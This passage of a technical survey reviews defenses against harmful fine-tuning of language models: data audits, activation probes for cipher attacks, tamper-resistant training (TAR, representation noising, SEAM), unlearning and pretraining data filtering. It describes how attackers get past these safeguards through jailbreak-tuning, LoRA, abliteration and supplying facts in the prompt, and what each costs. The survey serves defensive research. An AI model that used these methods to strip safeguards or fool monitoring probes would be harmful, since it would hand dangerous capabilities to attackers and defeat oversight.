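S(x) = ‖F(h(x) − h₀(x))‖²,

where h₀(x) and h(x) are the activations before and after fine-tuning. F filters out changes that mostly reflect writing style. A high average score suggests that the training data contained something harmful.

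In tests on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the method detected contamination when only 1% of the training examples were harmful, with a false alarm rate below 2.5%. A method that examined the models' written answers detected nothing until 7.5% of the examples were harmful. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona didn't raise the score.

These figures are much better than Egler and colleagues', but the test was easier in some ways. The harmful examples were all bad medical advice, and the largest of the four models had about 2 billion parameters. The method's sensitivity also varies between models. Parekh estimates that it can detect harmful data that makes up about 0.3% of the fine-tuning data on the smallest model, but that the share must reach about 4.5% on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. We don't know how well the method would work on a model hundreds of times larger.

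*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes an audit for training data that corrupts a model's behavior on a particular task. The audit can mistake ordinary learning for tampering. In three runs on 48 clean models, it wrongly flagged one model, then two, then one. Most of these false alarms came from a model that had learned from legitimate data to use the word "record" in nearly every reply. The audit couldn't distinguish this from planted bias without information about the model's training data. A provider has that data, so it could check it to rule out some false alarms.

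Customers already complain about false alarms. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that a dataset that had once passed the company's safety check now failed it with the same settings. A reply said OpenAI had since updated the system. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer complained that OpenAI had rejected clean training files without a clear explanation. We can't tell from such complaints how common the errors are, but they show why a provider can't keep making its checks stricter.

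### Monitoring the customized model

If a harmful model passes the audit, the provider can still catch it in use. Some attacks train a model to exchange harmful requests and answers in code, which ordinary text filters can't decode. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) tests whether a linear probe on the model's activations can detect these exchanges. Even when the text is in code, the activations have to represent its meaning, so the probe can pick up signs of harm in them.

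The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to use seven different codes. The probe detected between 96.8% and 100% of the harmful requests in each code, including codes it hadn't seen in training. OpenAI's moderation filter detected at most 0.2%. A general-purpose language model told to watch for coded messages detected all of them in some codes but only 45.8% in one.

Youstra and colleagues trained one probe on several fine-tuned versions of the same model, and it also worked on versions left out of its training. This avoided the need for a new probe for every customer, even though fine-tuning changes a model's activations. The training had to include some coded examples, because a probe trained only on plain text did poorly.

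The probe hasn't been tested against an attacker who knows about it, or against the attacks that Davies and colleagues designed. Testing against such an attacker is especially important here, because the attacker's training data helps shape the activations that the probe reads.

### Who can fine-tune what in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It stopped accepting new organizations in May 2026 and in July cut off those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers can't start new jobs after January 6, 2027. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14, when OpenAI retires the models they are based on. The published timeline doesn't include a reason, so we can't tell whether misuse was a factor.

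OpenAI's fine-tuning platform also didn't offer the company's strongest models. In mid-2026, its guide to supervised fine-tuning listed only three models, all from the GPT-4.1 family. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a second service, in which the customer supplies a program that scores the model's replies. That service supported only o4-mini, which OpenAI had scheduled for shutdown in October 2026. An attacker using these services could therefore remove the refusals of an older model, but not those of GPT-6 Astra.

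Thinking Machines offers a more flexible service called Tinker. Customers choose the training data, the loss function and the steps of the training process, while the company keeps the weights on its own servers. This freedom is useful for research, but it makes some defenses harder to apply. For instance, a provider can't easily add a penalty to a loss function that the customer writes.

Thinking Machines relies on its remaining ability to monitor how customers use a model, maintain guardrails and revoke access. It acknowledges that fine-tuning services like Tinker allow more serious misuse than ordinary requests do, but considers them less risky than releasing the weights, and suggests offering a model through them before releasing it. These controls add little protection for a model that is already public, such as the company's Inkling, because an attacker can download it and train it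 elsewhere to remove its refusals.

### What the provider still controls

Stanford HAI argues that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. That is true of refusals, which an attacker can train away from either kind of model. But an attacker using a hosted service still faces the provider's filters and account controls, and the provider can withdraw the customized model.

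In a hypothetical example, an attacker spends 20 hours preparing a training file that passes every check. The provider notices the misuse after 40 harmful answers, withdraws the model and blocks similar files. The attacker has spent half an hour of work per answer and must start again to get more. If the attacker had the weights, the same 20 hours of work would yield an unlimited number of answers, and nobody could withdraw the model.

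The advantage depends on the provider noticing the misuse. If it doesn't, the attacker can keep using the customized model until the provider retires it. Filters and monitoring therefore matter more for a fine-tuned model than for the original, because the attacker may have removed the fine-tuned model's refusals.

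## Training a model to resist retraining

Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune them without a provider checking the data or the result. Some researchers therefore try to change the weights before release so that harmful fine-tuning works badly. Harmless fine-tuning should still work, since letting others adapt a model is a main reason to release its weights.

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Self-Destructing Models* that adapting a released model to a harmful task should take so much data or computation that an attacker would rather start from scratch. In a small experiment, they largely prevented an older type of language model from learning to identify gender, without harming its ability to classify professions.

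*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for a successful defense. The model should need more training steps (updates to its weights) to become harmful. It should keep its ordinary abilities and learn harmless tasks about as easily as before. It should also resist training on harmful examples that the developer didn't use to build the defense. Meeting all four conditions at once is difficult. For instance, overwriting the weights with random numbers would remove the harmful abilities along with all the others.

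### TAR: training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, the developer repeatedly attacks a copy of the model and changes the original so that the attacks fail.

TAR starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to resist fine-tuning. To suppress knowledge about weapons, the researchers first trained Llama-3-8B so that its activations on dangerous text pointed in random directions. The next stage of training has two nested loops. In the inner loop, the developer copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might. The developer then measures how much dangerous ability the copy has regained. In the outer loop, the developer uses that measurement to adjust the original weights, discards the copy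 and starts again. The researchers ran the outer loop 750 times.

The outer loop lowers

λ₁ × E[R(a(θ), H)] + λ₂ × K(θ, B).

Here θ stands for the weights that the developer will release, a for a simulated attack drawn at random from a fixed set, and a(θ) for the weights after that attack. H is a collection of text about the dangerous subject. R, the resistance loss, is low when the attacked model does badly on H, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. B is a collection of ordinary text, and K measures how much ordinary ability the model has lost:

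K(θ, B) = average over texts x in B of [L(θ, x) + ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²].

L is the usual loss for predicting text, h(x) is the model's activations on x, and h₀(x) is its activations before the two loops began. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between resistance and ordinary ability. For biology, the researchers set λ₁ to 4 and λ₂ to 1.

In the first term, θ appears only inside a(θ). The developer can choose only the weights the attacker starts from, not what the attacker does.

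TAR approximates how a change in the original weights θ affects the weights 64 attack steps later, because computing this exactly may not be feasible. It treats each attack as adding a fixed shift s to the weights, a(θ) = θ + s. Any change to θ then changes the attacked weights by the same amount, so the developer can measure a gradient on the attacked copy and apply it directly to the original.

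The choice of R also matters a great deal. When the researchers chose R to make the attacker's training loss as high as possible, the simulated attack went badly for a few steps and then recovered. Choosing R to make the attacked copy as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better, and eventually held the simulated attacker back through all 64 steps.

The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons, on which guessing scores 25%. They attacked the defended models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, for 500 steps by default, and averaged the scores.

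| Subject | WMDP score, no defense | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | RMU, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR remained mostly effective under attack, whereas RMU, an earlier method of suppressing knowledge, lost most of its effect. But TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also less reliable against LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights.

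A version of TAR for protecting refusals did less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training. Circuit breakers did worse than either, at 84.8%, so a defense that helps against prompts may not help against retraining.

### Representation noising and self-destruction

Representation noising doesn't simulate an attack. Rosati and colleagues instead try to remove the information that an attacker's fine-tuning would build on. Training lowers

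S(θ) + α × N(θ) − β × A(θ).

S is the prediction loss on harmless text, so lowering it preserves ordinary ability. A is the prediction loss on harmful answers, and training raises it because of the minus sign. N measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. The numbers α and β set the balance among the three terms.

The noise term is necessary because a model can become bad at writing harmful answers while its activations still carry the information it needs to relearn them. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B on 10,000 harmful examples at three training speeds and scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 1. The undefended model scored 0.72 to 0.74, and a version without the noise term scored 0.70 to 0.77, so it had no lasting protection. The full method kept the score at 0.12 or 0.13.

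Henderson and colleagues used the name "self-destructing" for any model that resists harmful adaptation. Some later defenses fit the name more literally, because they let harmful fine-tuning succeed but make it ruin the model. One of these, SEAM, dates from 2025. Let g₁ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g₂ the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. SEAM's training lowers

cos(g₁, g₂),

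which pushes the two gradients in opposite directions. An attacker who takes a small training step of size η against g₁ changes the loss on harmless text by about −η × (g₁ · g₂). When the gradients point in opposite directions, this number is positive, so each step toward harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else.

A defense called CTRAP simulates one step of harmful retraining and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary conversation with a fixed error message. Defenses like this could deter an attacker who needs a capable assistant, but only if the attacker can't find a way to make the model harmful without triggering the damage.

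### Small changes overturned the early results

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) retested representation noising and TAR on the models that their inventors had released. For representation noising, they used the original code, data and settings, but shuffled the training examples. They tried three training speeds and repeated each attack five times. At two of the speeds, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

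TAR's protection also varied between runs of the same attack. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks failed completely and that a third raised the biology score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each of these attacks five times, and all three raised the score above 60% at least once. An attacker can run an attack that takes little compute five times and keep the best result, so the average score understates the danger.

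Some attacks on TAR failed because the model's gradients became enormous in the first few steps of fine-tuning, and the resulting updates seem to have ruined the model. When the researchers started the training more gently, the attacks recovered most of the suppressed knowledge every time. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected one version of R because it disrupted only the attacker's first few steps, but the version they chose may have had the same weakness.

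The failure against LoRA was also hard to see in the original average, because 20 of the 28 attacks in the first version of the TAR paper were variations on the same kind of fine-tuning with the same data, and only two used LoRA. The first version claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps, but a later version claims resistance to hundreds.

Even the format of the test questions affected the first TAR model's score. It scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but above 45%, without any fine-tuning, when Qi and colleagues used Llama's normal chat format and read the full answers. TAR's developers released a second model that fixed this problem, but it often replied with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a school mathematics test, compared with 74.4% for the undefended model. On one set of harmful requests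 unrelated to the suppressed knowledge, it gave harmful answers 18.8% of the time, up from 4.3%.

Fine-tuning on harmless data could also bring back the suppressed abilities. A hundred harmless examples largely restored harmful answers in the model with representation noising. Training the TAR model on text the developers had wanted it to remember restored much of its score on the weapons test. That text shouldn't have taught the model the missing knowledge, so the knowledge had probably stayed in the weights.

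Qi and colleagues recommend stating exactly which attacks a defense should withstand, as the makers of safes do. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A model's developers might similarly specify the kinds of fine-tuning it should withstand and the maximum number of steps. Testers would then look for the best attack within those limits.

### TamperBench

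Hossain and colleagues released TamperBench in February 2026 to make tests of different defenses comparable. They attacked 21 open-weight models, with up to 8 billion parameters, in nine ways. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that limit, the most harmful result could come from a model that the attack had made useless. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

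They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores an answer from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly it meets a harmful request. These were the six strongest attacks:

| Attack | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning of all the weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor | 0.79 |
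| Harmful fine-tuning in several languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a changed style | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning combines harmful fine-tuning with a jailbreak technique. Its strongest form was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models, but the differences were small, so an attacker loses little by choosing a simpler method. The other three attacks were an embedding attack and two kinds of fine-tuning on harmless data, both of which still made models more harmful.

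Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B with published defenses, including circuit breakers, a form of latent adversarial training, and TAR. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but before any attack the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from not following the required answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

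Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models themselves. TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Two other defenses destroyed most of the Llama models' general ability and still left them harmful after an attack.

The defenses did better against a much weaker attack, which lasted at most 64 steps and used data that was only 2% harmful. With carefully chosen settings, a defense called Booster cut the attacked Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07. This might help a company that fine-tunes a model on data it hasn't fully checked, or a provider of hosted fine-tuning, which can limit how long its customers train. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, every version the researchers tested still had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

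Larger models didn't seem any safer. In a preliminary test, harmful fine-tuning raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 to 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

### Training for longer

An attacker who meets resistance can keep training. The defender can simulate longer attacks too, but has to stop before release, while the attacker chooses how long to train afterward. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) examined 15 defenses in *A Few Steps Further* and found that each protects the model only against a limited kind of attack.

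| How the developer builds the defense | Examples | What the protection covers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the model safe under small changes to its weights or activations | Vaccine, VAA | Changes up to a set size |
| Remove harmful information from the activations | Representation noising | The activations that existed before release |
| Train against a simulated attack | TAR, Booster, CTRAP | Attacks like the short ones in training |
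| Tie harmful learning to a loss of ordinary ability | SEAM, SDD | Weights close enough to the released ones for the tie to hold |

The researchers then applied six of the defenses to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, passing through the data three times, at each of three training speeds. They measured harmfulness and general ability at 21 points in each of the 72 runs. The six defenses didn't include TAR, SEAM or representation noising.

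In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The smallest increase was only 0.022 on StrongREJECT's scale, so the average increase, 0.372, is better evidence of a general weakness than the number of runs that got worse. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest training speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended one finished at 0.528.

These four runs, all at the highest speed, show how much the results varied:

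| Defense and model | Harmfulness | General ability, start and end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP's trap reduced the model's ability somewhat, but the attacker still got a fairly capable model. VAA hindered the attacker more, leaving a Qwen3-8B model that did little better than guessing on multiple-choice tests.

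VAA's result on Zephyr-7B is the clearest success, and it held at all three speeds. However, the defended model's ability score before any attack was 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the undefended Zephyr, so a developer using this defense would have to give up about a third of the model's measured ability.

Each combination was run only once, so chance may have affected individual results, as it did in the earlier tests of TAR. The attack was also not tailored to any of the defenses. An attacker who adapted the method or trained for longer might have broken VAA on Zephyr too.

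Measuring a model throughout fine-tuning shows whether a defense delays an attack, stops it or ruins the model. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, also takes measurements throughout fine-tuning and combines them into a single score, the tamper resistance integral.

### Attacks that need no training

Most of these defenses assume that the attacker will fine-tune the model. But a model that already has harmful knowledge doesn't need to learn it, so an attacker may only need to get past the refusals. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried two methods that involve no training. One was abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the refusal direction, and the other was writing the opening of the reply. They reported these success rates against versions of Llama-3.1-8B on one set of harmful requests:

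| Defense | No attack | Writing the opening | Abliteration, best of 96 settings | Abliteration, one setting chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 13% | 20% | 85% | – |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 58% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 6% |

SEAM makes training on harmful answers damage the model's general abilities. Abliteration involves no training, so it largely avoids this damage. After abliteration, the SEAM model's score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

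TAR resisted better, though it had already reduced the model's score on the same knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%. Some of its apparent resistance may therefore come from a weaker model giving worse answers. The figures for the best of 96 settings also somewhat overstate the attacker's success, because they count a request as successful if any of the 96 edits worked on it. With one setting chosen in advance, abliteration barely did better against TAR than no attack.

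*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same general criticism of tests that involve only retraining. People who run their own copy of a model can change its prompts or activations, which takes far fewer resources than fine-tuning it.

Kuo and colleagues propose a partial remedy called Abliteration-Resistant Tuning (ART). Like TAR, it simulates an attack during training, but the attack is an edit rather than a fine-tuning run. At each step, the developer tries removing the refusal direction at every layer of a copy of the model and finds the layer where this makes harmful answers most likely. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the edited copy would be less likely to give those answers. A second part of the training preserves refusals in the unedited model.

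On a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%. It also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Adding ART to SEAM reduced abliteration's success rate from 80% to 64%, and adding ART to TAR reduced it from 76% to 55%.

The researchers also tried ART on Llama-3.1-8B. Alone, it made no difference to fine-tuning attacks, but together with TAR it reduced the success of both kinds of attack:

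| Defense on Llama-3.1-8B | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

Abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time in this experiment but only 26% in the earlier one, although both used the same base model and collection of harmful requests. The set-ups differed in other ways, so we shouldn't give much weight to the exact figures. An attacker who can choose the better of the two methods would still succeed against the combination of TAR and ART about two-thirds of the time.

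### What a delay is worth

Even a defense that eventually fails can slow attackers down, but only until someone shares a stripped copy of the model. How soon that happens depends partly on how many people are trying. In an invented example, 20 groups work independently on removing a model's safeguards, and each has a constant daily chance of success that would give it an average wait of 100 days. The average wait for the first success is

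100 ÷ 20 = 5 days.

If the first group publishes its copy, a defense that takes each group 100 days of work to remove protects the public for only five days. If that group keeps its copy private, the others still have to do the work themselves. A delay is therefore worth more against a thief or a government that has reasons not to share than against hobbyists who compete to publish uncensored models.

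A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates what a delay costs an attacker in money. The most resistant safeguard it considers, filtering dangerous material out of the training data, would cost about $200 in computation to undo on a model with 7 billion parameters. The cost also falls over time. The post uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI that hardware gives about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year, and that better algorithms bring the total improvement to about 4.2 times. To keep the cost above $10,000 for three years, a safeguard would have to cost an attacker at least

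$10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000

today if only hardware improves, or

$10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $741,000

if algorithms keep improving as well.

Larger models might cost more to retrain. The post uses the formula

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)ᵏ,

where C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, N is the size of the larger model, and k describes how quickly the cost grows with size. If k is 1, the $200 estimate becomes about $86,000 for a model with 3 trillion parameters, roughly the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. That would stay above $10,000 for three years if only hardware improves, but not at the faster rate. Nobody has published a measurement of k, according to the post. It could be below 1, because larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

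The cost of training a similar model from scratch also limits how much any such defense can cost an attacker, because an attacker can train a new model if removing the safeguard would cost more. That limit drops as training gets cheaper. The post gives the example of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, which cost an estimated $10 million to train. At the faster rate, training a model like it would cost less than $100,000 within four years.

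These figures leave out skilled labor, which may be a larger obstacle for some attackers. But AI agents can increasingly do the engineering work, so that obstacle is shrinking as well. Attackers who plan to make a biological weapon also have to pay for laboratory work, and those who can afford it may not be put off by another $10,000.

The post concludes that such safeguards can at best provide time to put other protections in place. A delay of a few months could be valuable if, for example, software companies used it to fix flaws that a stripped model would help attackers find. The developer can't extend the delay after release, so those companies would need to start work before someone publishes a stripped copy.

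## Removing dangerous knowledge from the model

Most of the defenses described so far leave a model's dangerous knowledge in place and try to stop attackers from using it. A developer can also try to make sure the model doesn't have it. A jailbreak makes a model answer, but the answer can draw only on what the model has learned, what it can work out and what the attacker provides. If a model has learned very little virology, it will still get virology questions wrong after a jailbreak.

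Knowledge removed from a model is missing for someone who downloads the weights just as it is for a chatbot user, and the downloader can't restore it by turning off a safeguard. They can train the model on the missing knowledge, though, so the defense adds at most the time and money that training takes.

Developers can remove knowledge in two ways. Unlearning changes a finished model so it does badly on a chosen subject. Data filtering removes text about the subject before training, so the model never learns it.

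### Unlearning

Unlearning began as a way to honor requests to delete personal data. *Exact* unlearning produces a model that nobody could tell apart from one retrained without the data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a way to guarantee this by splitting up the training data and keeping intermediate copies of the model, but it costs too much for large language models. Developers therefore approximate. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the typical objective, in which training lowers

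L_forget(θ; F) + λ × L_retain(θ; R).

Here θ is the model's weights, F is the material to forget, and R is everything else. The first term is low when the model does badly on F, the second is low when it still does well on R, and λ sets the balance between them.

Methods differ mainly in the forget term. A simple one reverses ordinary training and makes the hazardous text less likely. RMU, the method that lost most of its effect in the tests of TAR, works on activations instead. It pushes the activations on hazardous text toward a random direction and holds those on other text in place, as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) explains. In symbols, the two terms are averages of

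‖h(x) − c × u‖² for hazardous text and ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖² for other text,

where h₀(x) and h(x) are the activations before and after unlearning, u is the random direction and c sets how far to push.

This objective doesn't measure whether the knowledge has been removed from the weights. Training can satisfy it by scrambling the activations at one layer while leaving the facts intact elsewhere in the model. An attacker then only has to undo the scrambling to recover them.

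The evidence suggests that a model usually still holds dangerous knowledge after training meant to remove it. When an attacker restores the knowledge by training the model on hazardous text, the text may have taught it again. But *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Stickland in which ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data brought the knowledge back, much as harmless data had done with TAR, so the weights must still have held it. According to research cited in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), jailbreaks or a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore the lost ability at negligible cost.

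A low score on a test of hazardous knowledge can't show that unlearning has deleted that knowledge. The developer has to fine-tune the model and test it again to see whether the knowledge returns. Unlearning may still help a provider that keeps the weights private and doesn't offer fine-tuning, since its customers can't use the easiest method of recovering the knowledge.

### Deep Ignorance

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that was never trained on a dangerous subject is harder to make dangerous. They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general web text and then 50 billion tokens with more instructional and specialized material. The researchers removed the biology covered by WMDP, the multiple-choice test used in the TAR experiments. This biology stands in for weapons knowledge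 without being dangerous itself.

The filter in EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* project has two stages. The researchers first built a blocklist by having a language model list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject to be removed. A simple program then approved every training document that contained fewer than two of these terms. About 92% of the general web documents passed. According to the project's blog post, the blocklist held about 6,000 terms and the filter covered more than 400 million documents.

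Flagged documents went to a classifier that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 examples to separate the hazardous subject from ordinary biology. The classifier was small and read only the flagged documents, so it used an estimated 0.83% of the computation needed to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 data-center processors.

The researchers used the filter at two strengths. The strong version skipped the classifier and deleted everything the blocklist flagged, which came to 8.42% of documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the second. The weak version did the same in the first phase but used the classifier in the second, where it deleted only 4.96% of documents. Both versions removed a lot of harmless text. Every model still trained on the same number of tokens, because the researchers repeated some documents in the filtered models'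 training data.

Someone who always picks the longest answer on the standard WMDP biology test scores 46%, and the researchers had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached 50%. They therefore built two stricter tests of what the models knew. One kept 868 questions that other models couldn't answer from the choices alone. The other had 1,076 questions and scored each possible answer separately, so the model couldn't compare them.

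On the test that scored answers separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but circuit breakers suppressed the knowledge slightly more than filtering did. The researchers saw no overall drop in performance on ordinary tests, which covered 53 non-biology subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

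### How much retraining the filtered models resisted

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous documents for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning better than models with circuit breakers, whether or not those also had latent adversarial training. The researchers estimated a more than tenfold improvement, since other published safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps.

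Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not change the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid the circuit breakers. Filtering therefore helps companies that adapt an open-weight model to their own work, because they won't bring the knowledge back by accident.

The attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two processors. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, those 34 processor-hours would cost about $100, the same order of magnitude as the $200 that the Effective Altruism Forum post estimated for undoing this kind of filter. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can run thousands more at little extra cost.

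They expect data to be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP tests and datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless substitute. That seems right for knowledge that few people have, but it is less convincing for text filtered out of a public web collection, since other people can find at least some of it. Fine-tuning on the excluded material can also be quite effective. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* cites a 2025 study in which fine-tuning Evo 2, the DNA model, on the viral genomes left out of its training improved some of its dual-use abilities, which have both helpful and harmful uses.

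Besides keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model, the researchers tried teaching it false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. The false documents made the model slightly slower to learn the real material, but often raised its score on tests of hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the documents made it familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

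### Giving the model the missing facts

An attacker may not need to retrain a filtered model, because the model can use information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the summary. A model with a search tool could find such text itself.

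Circuit breakers covered this weakness, since they disrupt the model's processing of the subject wherever the facts come from. The combination did well until the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary:

| Attack | Access needed | Filtering | Circuit breakers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 example questions with answers in the prompt | Black-box | Helps somewhat | Helps more | Resists |
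| The relevant text in the prompt | Black-box | Fails | Resists | Resists |
| Fine-tuning on hazardous text | Full weight access | Resists | Weaker | About the same as filtering |
| Fine-tuning, with the relevant text in the prompt | Full weight access | Fails | Fails | Fails |

How much this matters depends on what the attacker can already find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model's help. But a novice might need the model mainly to explain the document and apply it, and filtering doesn't remove that help.

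On a hosted service, the same weakness can be useful, because a provider could train one filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a vetted scientist is using it.

### Other studies of filtering

Results elsewhere have been less consistent. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a medium-sized Anthropic model. Its score on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, with no significant loss in general knowledge, prose or code. There was little to remove, since even the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing. The researchers left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

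They also found that the most accurate classifier doesn't necessarily make the best filter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, was the most accurate of their classifiers on test documents. But when they used it to recheck documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the trained model's hazardous knowledge rose slightly. The test documents were artificial, and the researchers think real training text may differ from them. A developer may therefore have to train a model, which is expensive, to find out whether a filter works.

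Filtering did even worse on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model maliciously to test its risks and found that the filtering had been ineffective. Casper and colleagues suspect that a filter's details matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish how much text they removed or how much computation they used, so outsiders can't tell why one filter works and another doesn't.

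Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science or engineering than for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that general tendencies are harder to filter out because they don't depend on special knowledge. Building a weapon requires precise facts that appear in few documents, but a model can be insulting or willing to help a criminal without such facts. If they are right, filtering can't replace refusal training.

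### Filtering single tokens

Deleting a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph loses the rest of its text, but keeping the document can teach the model the dangerous material, because models learn from fragments. OpenAI trained its early model GPT-2 on English documents, and it still learned some basic French from French phrases in those documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. A classifier flags the tokens to filter, and training either skips them when updating the weights or replaces them with a blank. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's ability in biology, a closely related subject. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

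They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering worked better as models grew. They measured this by how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. The largest model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation when they filtered tokens, and about 1/30 when they filtered documents. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

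The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, not how much effort an attacker would need to restore that knowledge. Rathi and Radford report that filtering was ten times as robust to fine-tuning attacks as a leading unlearning method. That is a real gain, but fine-tuning attacks on unlearning take so little effort that ten times as much may still be easy for an attacker.

In these experiments, the models with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. A developer can therefore use filtering and refusal training together, despite the worry that a model without dangerous knowledge might not recognize a dangerous request well enough to refuse it.

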